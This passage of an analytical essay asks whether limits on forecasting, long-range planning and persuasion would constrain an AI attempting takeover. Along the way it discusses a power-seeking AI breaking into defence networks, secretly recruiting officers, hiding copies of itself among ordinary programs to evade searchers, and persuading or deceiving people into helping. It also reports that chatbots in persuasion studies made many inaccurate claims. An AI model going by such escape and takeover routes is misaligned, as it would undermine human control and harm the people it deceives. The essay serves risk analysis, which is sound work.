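Accuracy also declines at different rates for different subjects. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published an analysis of forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Nuclear programmes take decades and leave visible signs, which may be why knowing more about them helped.

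Expert knowledge sometimes gives forecasters little advantage, even over a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with experts on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that they answered in 2022 and whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Both groups may have been close to the best accuracy possible, or the experts' knowledge may have helped them about as much as the superforecasters' technique helped the superforecasters.

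### The Fragile Families Challenge

If missing information were the main obstacle, very detailed data should make people's lives much easier to predict. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested this in the Fragile Families Challenge, published in 2020, using a study that had followed more than 4,000 American children from birth. Entrants received nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family, covering the child's first nine years. For half the families, they also received six outcomes from when the child was 15, such as school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

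The 160 teams did poorly, although many used advanced machine learning. Compared with predicting the average for everyone, the best predictions reduced the squared error by about 20 per cent for school grades and material hardship, and by only about 5 per cent for the other four outcomes. A simple statistical model that used just four pieces of information did nearly as well. The size of the error also depended much more on the family being predicted than on the method.

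To find out why, Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. They reported in 2024 that some errors arose because important things had happened after the child turned nine, the surveys had never asked about some things that mattered, and some answers were too crude to capture what they were supposed to measure. No method could have overcome these problems with the data it had. The predictions also suffered from learning error, because 4,000 families are too few to reveal how thousands of facts combine. A larger study could reduce this error.

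The challenge is strong evidence that having a lot of data about someone doesn't make the next six years of their life predictable, but it is weaker evidence about shorter forecasts. A conspirator who wants to know whether a colonel will obey an order next week doesn't need to predict the colonel's life from childhood, and can keep gathering information until the day before.

### AI against superforecasters

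The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. All its questions are about the future, so no model can have had access to the answers. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous writer, each round contains 500 questions. Software generates half of them from records such as share prices, interest rates and counts of violent events. The others come from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and from forecasting websites.

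Each generated question can cover up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead, but a forecast counts only once its date has passed. New systems join the main leaderboard after 50 days, so their first scores don't measure how well they forecast events years ahead.

Superforecasters were clearly ahead of AI models until recently. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model (lower is better). The institute expected AI to catch up in late 2026.

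It happened slightly earlier. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 per cent of the time.

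Harford gives later scores on the test's index, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50 per cent earns 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. A forecaster could get 68.9 by giving a 68.9 per cent chance to everything that then happened. Harford notes that such a score is much better than guesswork but far from omniscience. The index does not separate unavoidable error from poor judgement, so we do not know how much closer to 100 anyone could get.

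A weakness of the comparison is that the 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have been answering different questions since. The institute adjusts for the questions' difficulty but admits the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely revised their answers, although teams that discuss and update their forecasts do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the point is fair because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was specifically about teams. Good Judgment also complains that some of the market questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, test little geopolitical judgement.

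### Forecasters who can see the odds

On the market questions, ForecastBench showed both the models and the superforecasters the market price from ten days before the forecast was due. A price of 36 cents for a bet that pays a dollar means traders think the event has roughly a 36 per cent chance. A model could therefore do well by copying the traders. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

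Dominus calculated how much the prices help. ForecastBench runs its own basic models, which cannot search for news, both with and without them:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50 per cent | 50 |
| Basic models without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| Basic models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
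| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had seen. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found none that demonstrably beat it, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. High scores on these questions therefore mostly reflect the crowd's accuracy. Good Judgment describes a similar result from the Financial Times, which tested an AI system on the US central bank's interest rate decisions. The system relied heavily on market data and matched the market but did not beat it.

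However, some forecasts are more accurate than market prices. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts made the day before the election for 16 races. Assuming the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086 and the prediction market's was 0.101 (lower is better). The superforecasters were also ahead if the Democrat lost there. Sixteen races on the same day are a small sample, especially since a national swing affects them all.

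AI systems have apparently beaten markets too. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes meeting the founder of a start-up whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This is compatible with Dominus's finding, because a trader can choose the few markets where the price looks most wrong, while ForecastBench scores a system on all its questions. The founder did not expect to repeat this, since the AI had already taken most of the easy profits.

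### Live tournaments in 2026

The forecasting website Metaculus has compared AI systems with people more directly. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament between a team of ten of the site's best forecasters, called Pros, and a team of ten AI bots. Both teams answered the same 99 questions about events in the first five months of 2026, on subjects including elections, wars, petrol prices and car sales. Sixty-three questions required a yes or no, 27 a number and nine a choice from a list.

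The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had an hour and a half, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from them. The bots could search the web, so they presumably had access to betting odds when a market covered the same event. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, so luck on these questions didn't affect which bots it picked.

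On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score was 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what actually happened. Zero means that the teams were equally accurate. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far:

| Tournament | Bots' average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
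| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means giving the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the Pros did, and −0.26 means about a quarter of a per cent less. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, although four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. This result is better evidence of parity than ForecastBench's, because the Pros worked as a team and answered the same questions at the same time as the bots.

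AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions each season. In spring 2026 people took the first two places and an AI came third. Metaculus forecasters then gave a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer contest. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that a bot had won. Luck heavily affects a single contest with so few questions, so the win adds only a little to the evidence.

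Earlier claims that AI had equalled superforecasters were weaker. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, explains that most of them came from tests on past events. A model may have the outcome in its training data or find it by accident in a search, a problem the live tournaments avoid.

AI still seems to be worse at conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had found a significant weakness here about a year earlier. Researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters. An agent choosing between plans would need answers to this kind of question.

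### A shared ceiling or a stage on the way up?

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, counts their forecasting claim among those that events have already refuted or soon will. That is premature, because Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not forecast meaningfully better than trained people, and so far it has only matched them. But AI closed a large gap in little more than a year, and there is no sign yet of where its progress will stop.

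We would expect parity if people and AI had both reached the irreducible error. We would also expect it, for a short time, if AI were overtaking people on its way to a much higher level, as chess programs did in the 1990s. Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things but has found no decisive refutation of this prediction. In July he expected the answer to be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two. The bots' score changed too little between spring and summer to favour either explanation.

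AI forecasting might also level off near the human level even if much better forecasts were possible. Models learn from what people have written and often have access to people's bets. A system that mostly imitated good human forecasters would end up about as good as they are.

Disagreement between good forecasters suggests that their forecasts could be improved. If two forecasters have the same information and both use it perfectly, they must give the same probability. Suppose one says 60 per cent and the other 80 per cent. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10, while a forecast of 70 per cent would have scored 0.09. If it doesn't happen, their average is 0.50 and a forecast of 70 per cent would have scored 0.49. The combined forecast beats their average by 0.01 either way, so at least one of them was less accurate than it was possible to be.

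Real forecasters do disagree. On the eve of the Senate election in Iowa, superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52 per cent chance and the market gave him 43 per cent. In Metaculus's spring tournament, combining the two best bots produced better forecasts than the best bot alone, so even the best bot had room to improve. Teams of up to ten bots did about as well as the pair, and larger teams did worse.

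In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) gives practical reasons to expect further progress. A year earlier he wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind. Bots still cannot open some web pages, are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that other forecasters would make. But they can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, a bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, but the faults he describes are easy to believe, and some should be easy to fix.

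People will improve too, partly by using AI. The Metaculus review cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers people who use simple automated tools, so a fair test would have to include such teams. But if the tools become better forecasters than the people using them, we will no longer learn much about human ability from the comparison.

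AI will probably become somewhat better than the best people at forecasting events over the next few months, but it is much less likely to foresee politics decades ahead. Superforecasters could predict events about 300 days away as well as ordinary volunteers predicted events 100 days away. If AI could triple that range again, it would reach about the same accuracy for events two and a half years away, which would still leave a great deal of uncertainty.

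Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about forecasts from public information, an AI seeking power might also have private information. Superforecasters work mostly from news and published data. An AI that had broken into a defence ministry's computers could read officers' messages to one another, which would lower the irreducible error only for the AI. Its opponents could limit this advantage by keeping their most important discussions off computers. The advantage would also be limited because some officers will not decide what to do until the moment arrives.

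### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that one kind of event was beyond prediction for any mind. His argument, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), runs roughly as follows:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

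The logical argument for the second premise is that anyone who could predict the content of a discovery would already have made it. Popper said that calculating machines, like scientists, could not predict their own future results before reaching them. In 1933, for example, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Soon afterwards Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and within twelve years there were atomic bombs.

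Popper's argument is convincing about the content of discoveries but less so about their timing and effects. Engineers predicted for decades that computer chips would improve at a steady rate, without knowing how each improvement would work. Popper accepted that some social predictions are possible, such as what will happen to an economy under given conditions. Most political events over a few weeks or months also depend little on new science.

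Recent AI progress shows how new knowledge can surprise forecasters. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. He counts this forecast among their failures. One miss proves little, because events with a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in twenty. But Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. They could have given a solution a higher probability without knowing how the problem would be solved, so the mistake can't be excused on logical grounds alone.

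Popper's argument restricts only what an agent can predict about its own discoveries. It doesn't stop an agent that has already made a discovery from predicting that others will make it later, much as a teacher can predict what a class will learn next term. In a struggle with people, an AI that was ahead of them in science could not foresee its own next breakthrough, but it could plan around discoveries it had made and kept secret. No human forecaster would know enough to allow for those discoveries.

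## Does greater intelligence help with long-term plans?

If nobody can forecast politics far ahead, a plan that depends on such forecasts will probably fail, however intelligent the planner is. Barak and Edelman used this idea in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) to argue that AI systems would not inevitably become the leaders of society. They expect AI to surpass people at hacking, software engineering and parts of science, but to have a much smaller advantage in long-term strategy.

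They distinguish two kinds of goal. A programmer or a bridge designer has a short-term goal, because other people can test the work on its own merits. The leader of a company or country has a long-term goal, because nobody can judge a strategy with confidence until somebody has carried it out. Their argument then goes roughly like this:

1. The further ahead anyone tries to predict a complex system with many people in it, the larger the unavoidable error becomes.
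2. Beyond some point, the best analysis predicts no better than a simple rule of thumb, which takes only limited skill to use. For example, the historical average is about as good a guide to the weather several months ahead as a complicated model.
3. Greater intelligence therefore gives a large advantage in short-term work but only a small one in long-term strategy.
4. People can use AI tools for the short-term work and set the strategy themselves.
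5. An AI with long-term goals of its own would therefore not have an overwhelming advantage over people with such tools.

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, while AI runs every part of the other. The advisers in the first firm can explain their suggestions, for example by saying that selling a product at a loss would win customers. The AI chief executive might follow a strategy that has no short explanation, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen after analyzing thousands of possible continuations. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work outside games, and they doubt that a company's board would trust one blindly.

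They also expect long-term strategy to be harder to train. Reinforcement learning improves a system by rewarding good results, so a system that almost never reaches a good result has little to learn from. If each step an untrained system takes has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, the system will get through 10 steps about 90 per cent of the time, but through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. Unlike a chess program, a negotiator can't go back to an earlier position and try something else.

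### The Swedish test scores

As evidence for the third step, Barak and Edelman use data from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, who matched Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests with their later occupations. The scores range from 1 to 9, with an average of 5.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
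| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

The leaders, who make the longest-term decisions, scored lower than the professionals, although the heads of the largest companies earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent if quick information processing were the key to leadership. They think companies that pay so much would already have hired cleverer people if that brought better results.

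However, the heads of the largest companies scored almost as high as the lawyers. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the company, so intelligence may well help people to run larger organisations or to win the top jobs in them. The division of occupations is also questionable. A reader of the essay pointed out that scientists follow research programmes that take decades, while many politicians plan only for the next election.

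AI Impacts suggests that intelligence may trade off against other skills a chief executive needs, such as charisma. Even without such a trade-off, people chosen for several qualities will on average be less exceptional in each one than people chosen for that quality alone. Suppose that success as a chief executive depends equally on ten unrelated traits, including intelligence. People three standard deviations above average overall, about one in 740, would on average be only 0.95 standard deviations above average in intelligence. That is close to the Swedish figure for large companies, even though intelligence matters as much as each of the other traits in this example. A candidate who was average in the other nine traits would need to be 9.5 standard deviations above average in intelligence to do equally well. No human comes close to that level, so data about humans can't show what an AI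 at that level would achieve.

### Diminishing returns and the human level

AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence probably brings smaller gains over long horizons, but does not accept that the best possible strategist would be only about as good as a person. Rules of thumb for a chaotic world may be hard to discover and to apply well. Suppose successive improvements in reasoning raise a planner's success rate from 40 per cent to 60, then 70, then 75. Each gain is smaller than the last, but a person at 40 per cent would still lose badly to an AI at 75. Barak and Edelman therefore need evidence for their second step that people already use the best rules, and the Swedish scores don't provide it.

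Another reader objected that wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries, unlike the weather, which always returns to its seasonal average. Barak replied that a simple rule predicts such growth best and that the rest is noise. That may be true of the world economy as a whole, but the outcome of a contest for power depends on who gets the growth. If one firm's decisions make it grow 1 per cent a month faster than a rival of equal size, it will be 3.3 times the rival's size after ten years, even if nobody in the firm looks more than a month ahead.

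Several readers thought that takeover did not depend on long-range planning. An AI with no special talent for such planning would choose simple plans that bring quick results, such as breaking into computers and running copies of itself on them. Barak and Edelman expect AI to become better than people at hacking, but they answer that defenders will have the same tools and could use them to produce much more provably secure software. The outcome would then depend on the balance between attack and defence, and the unpredictability of the distant future would matter little.

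It is also uncertain how much the human partner would contribute. Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program regularly beat programs alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since programs became much stronger, presumably because the person no longer adds anything. Business differs from chess, and customers or allies might trust a human leader more than an AI. But a leader who loses money whenever she overrules her AI adviser may soon stop overruling it, leaving the AI to make the decisions.

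### Fixed plans and policies

The case against long-range planning is most convincing for fixed plans, in which the planner chooses every action in advance. A planner can instead follow a policy, which is a rule for choosing each action based on what has happened so far. AlphaZero, the game-playing program that Barak and Edelman use as an example of long-term planning, follows a policy, since it chooses each move after seeing the opponent's reply.

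A ship on a long voyage shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that every hour, wind and currents push the ship to the left or right by a random distance, typically 1 kilometre. If the captain sets a course and never changes it, some of the pushes cancel out, and after *n* hours the ship is typically √*n* kilometres off course. Now suppose that the captain checks the position every hour and steers back half of the error. If *V* is the average squared error, each hour halves the old error, which divides *V* by four, and then adds a new push:

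*V*<sub>new</sub> = *V*/4 + 1

This settles at *V* = 4/3, which is a typical error of about 1.15 kilometres.

| Hours at sea | Typical error with a fixed course | Typical error with hourly correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 km | 1 km |
| 4 | 2 km | 1.15 km |
| 100 | 10 km | 1.15 km |
| 10,000 | 100 km | 1.15 km |

The captain never predicts the wind or removes the whole error, but the ship can sail for more than a year without drifting far. As in controlling chaotic systems, an agent with a policy mainly has to predict as far as its next correction, which may come long before the project ends.

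Frequent corrections matter more than perfect ones. A captain who removed the entire error, but only once every 25 hours, would typically be 5 kilometres off course by each correction. Infrequent correction would be a problem for Barak and Edelman's first firm in a fast-moving contest, because an executive who reviews decisions once a day can't respond as quickly as an AI that reviews them every minute.

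But the captain can correct only errors that can be measured, and an AI that was secretly recruiting army officers might be unable to tell that one of them had informed on it. Some errors also can't be reversed. If there are rocks 3 kilometres from the course, a captain who corrects only once every 25 hours may hit them before the next check. An open attempt to seize power has many opportunities for irreversible errors.

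### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

Another argument against superhuman planning comes from economics. Friedrich Hayek argued in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no central planner could run an economy as well as a market does, because the relevant knowledge is never all in one place. A shipper knows which cargo vessels are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which properties will soon be available. Such facts change daily, so a planning office would receive many of them too late.

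Some useful knowledge is also tacit: people can use it but can't fully put it into words. A mechanic may hear that an engine is about to fail but be unable to explain what is wrong with the sound. Markets let people act on knowledge that only others have. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

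An AI with many copies and sensors could overcome part of this difficulty. Satellites and radio signals already show where cargo ships are, and a microphone on every engine could let an AI hear more failing engines than any mechanic does in a lifetime. Hayek recommended leaving decisions to the person on the spot, and copies of the AI could make those decisions in millions of places at once. The copies could coordinate with each other through prices, as people do, or buy what they needed in human markets, without having to send everything they knew to a central planner.

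Sensors can't collect knowledge that doesn't exist yet. Hayek later described competition as a way of discovering things that nobody would otherwise know, such as whether customers will like a new product. People might also hide what they know from an AI they distrust, or lie to it. An AI that ruled an unwilling population would probably misjudge much of what happened in homes and workshops.

Hayek argued that central planning is inefficient because knowledge is dispersed among many people, but an inefficient government can still hold power. The Soviet Union planned its economy centrally for about sixty years and suffered chronic shortages, yet the Communist Party stayed in control for most of that time. The East India Company knew far less about Bengal than Bengalis did, but it still ruled Bengal, relying on local officials to collect taxes. Dispersed knowledge would make an AI's rule more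 wasteful and leave people some bargaining power, but it would not prevent the AI from taking control.

### Deception in war

Enemies have a stronger reason than customers to hide what they know. In his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, RAND researcher Edward Geist doubts that AI will find every missile launcher and submarine, which some strategists fear would let one side destroy the other's nuclear weapons in a single attack. He argues that AI can also help the hiding side produce false evidence, and that working out the best strategy against an opponent with hidden forces can require more computation than any machine could perform.

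Deception can be effective even against a very intelligent attacker. Suppose a country has 10 missile launchers and 90 decoys that look identical to every sensor. An attacker with 20 missiles, each of which destroys one target, will hit two real launchers on average. The chance of hitting all ten is about one in 94 million. More intelligence doesn't improve these odds, because the attacker has no evidence that distinguishes a launcher from a decoy. It helps only if the defender makes a mistake, such as sending fuel trucks only to the real launchers.

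Geist's point about computation is weaker. Finding the perfect strategy in a large game with hidden information is infeasible, but a good strategy may be enough to win. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker without coming close to finding a perfect strategy. The researchers needed 10,000 hands to measure its advantage reliably, because the result of any single hand depends mostly on luck. A war is more like a single hand than 10,000, and its rules are not fixed, so a better strategist could still lose.

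If Geist is right, nuclear states could probably keep enough weapons hidden to retaliate, even against a superintelligence. That would deter an AI whose data centres were in known places, but an AI could use deception too, by hiding copies of itself among ordinary programs. People searching for those copies would face the same problem as an attacker searching for hidden weapons. The difficulty of searching helps whoever is hiding, which in the early stages of a takeover would often be the AI.

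### How long can AI agents keep working?

An agent carrying out a policy over months or years has to remember what it is doing and avoid serious mistakes. The most widely cited measurements of long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An AI has a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours if METR predicts that it will succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon is not how long an AI can work alone, since AI usually finishes the tasks it succeeds at several times faster than people do.

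Time horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests contained few tasks that long. METR added much longer tasks in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR estimated, rather than measured, most of the human times for the new tasks.

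The trend seems more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's earlier results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

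AI does worse where success is harder to check. METR asked models to design tests that its researchers could use, but the staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the best recent models were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

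Faisal also describes a calculation that the investor Ramez Naam made from data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam estimated that the time horizon for an 80 per cent success rate on employees' real tasks was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

This pattern fits Barak and Edelman's expectation that AI would be best at work people can grade. Their worry about training looks less serious than it did in 2022, because reinforcement learning has made AI much better at long programming tasks, where a computer can check the result.

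### Simulated and real businesses

Running a business is closer to strategy than programming is. In Petersson's (2025) simulation *Vending-Bench*, an AI manages a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each step is easy, but every model failed badly in some runs. Some models misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and others got stuck in irrelevant "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. The failures didn't coincide with the model's memory filling up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

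A harder version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and starts the AI with $500. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard with an average of about $15,500 at the end of the year. The best models work steadily through the 3,000 to 6,000 messages of a run, and they find good prices by bargaining or changing suppliers. The models apply these short-term skills repeatedly, which is how a policy can succeed without forecasting the year in detail.

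Models have done less well with real businesses. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each invented and ran five businesses with real money and customers, and all 15 businesses lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each business had $1,000 and could not contact potential customers uninvited. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but it spent little on advertising and sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales and lost about $200 per business. Most human founders would also fail to make a profit in 77 hours, so the experiment is weak evidence about what these models could do in a year.

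### Long tasks and long-range strategy

A task can take a person a long time without requiring them to look far ahead. METR excludes the most obvious cases by counting a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complicated program, where each repair reveals a new fault. This requires persistence and memory, but the goal stays the same, the computer reports errors promptly, and no opponent is trying to stop the repair.

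A strategist has to choose the goal as well as pursue it, and may wait months to learn whether a decision was right. Rivals also adapt to the strategist's decisions. An AI that completes a week's programming in a day has not shown that it can handle any of this. Even the dishonest suppliers in Vending-Bench only want the agent's money, whereas people who discovered an attempt to seize power would try to shut the AI down.

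Progress on long tasks still matters, because an agent that loses track of its work after an hour can't keep correcting its course for a year. The early vending-machine agents failed in this way, even though their tasks required very little foresight. Later models are much steadier, so AI is getting better at following a long-running policy. It remains unclear whether AI can judge distant consequences better than people can.

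## How far can people be persuaded?

An AI that can't carry a rifle or repair a generator could still get people to do these things, and most routes to takeover depend on human help at some point. Officers have to join a coup, operators have to leave the servers running, and somebody has to build whatever weapon an AI designs. If no agent can persuade people to do much that they would otherwise refuse, these routes become harder, and later improvements in AI won't make them easier.

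### Chaos in the brain

One way to manipulate someone would be to make a working copy of their brain, try thousands of messages on it, and send the person whichever worked best. AI Impacts argues that chaos rules this out, because the copy's chaotic activity would diverge from the original's within about a second. During an epileptic seizure, for example, small differences in the brain's electrical activity double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At 0.4 seconds per doubling, a difference grows about 33-million-fold in ten seconds, roughly the time it takes to read a short message.

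The evidence for chaos is much better for some parts of the nervous system than for the whole brain. AI Impacts cites experiments that found chaos in single neurons of sea slugs and lobsters and in small networks of guinea pig neurons. Seizures are clearly chaotic too, but researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal human brain activity show chaos or only noise. The idea that the brain amplifies the random motion of single atoms until it changes what a person does is also a conjecture. AI Impacts thinks this probably happens in some parts of the brain some of the time.

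People are still fairly predictable. Someone who promises to come to dinner on Friday usually comes, even if the activity of their neurons in the meantime is unpredictable. AI Impacts suggests that some behaviour doesn't depend on chaotic activity in the brain, and that chaotic activity can have stable statistics. People can also predict one another by imagining themselves in the same position, because their brains work in similar ways.

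Familiar situations may even suppress chaos. The neurons that process smell in a rabbit normally fire chaotically, but when the rabbit recognises a smell, they settle into a regular rhythm that differs for each smell. Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes recordings from inside the brains of twenty people over 3 to 12 days of ordinary life. Their brain networks formed stable states that predicted what they were doing, with chaotic bursts when they switched activities.

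Chaos therefore rules out an exact forecast of someone's thoughts, but a persuader needs to know only how likely a message is to work. If an AI could copy a brain, it could run the copy a thousand times and count how often the message worked, although the odds might change. It could also test its messages on real people. It would have to try each message on about 4,000 people to distinguish one that persuades 12 per cent of them from one that persuades 10 per cent, which is not many people for a popular chatbot. In a conversation, it can also adjust its approach after every reply.

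AI Impacts said only that a fairly low ceiling on persuasion is plausible. It suggested checking how well people have been able to brainwash one another, but had not done so.

### Acting against one's own interest

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They think people are already near the limit of what is possible in persuasion, as in forecasting elections, and that AI's greater speed is irrelevant to most real tasks.

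Narayanan and Kapoor regard self-interest as the critical part of the prediction. Some earlier tests of AI persuasion only asked people whether they believed a claim. Others asked them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which Narayanan and Kapoor point out people often do voluntarily. Neither kind of test shows that an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

Their condition is less clear than it looks, because people who act against their own interest usually don't know they are doing so. A fraud victim who sends away her savings expects to get more money back. The prediction therefore has to cover deception as well as open argument, and deception is easier to study in an experiment.

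### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Most experiments have measured whether a conversation changes an opinion, which is a less demanding test. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive unmodified model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinions by about 12 points compared with a control group. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

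The researchers also measured what made the models more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

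The small effect of personal information is surprising, because many people fear that AI will find each person's weakness. The number of factual claims a model made mattered much more. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

Many of these claims were wrong. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, down from 78 per cent. But the falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, since telling another model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. The researchers estimated that a model using the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

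These figures don't show a ceiling. A hundred times as much computation would add only about 3 points if the trend continued, but better training after a model is built could add more. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that human psychology sets a hard limit on persuasion, but don't say where that limit might be.

### AI against human persuaders

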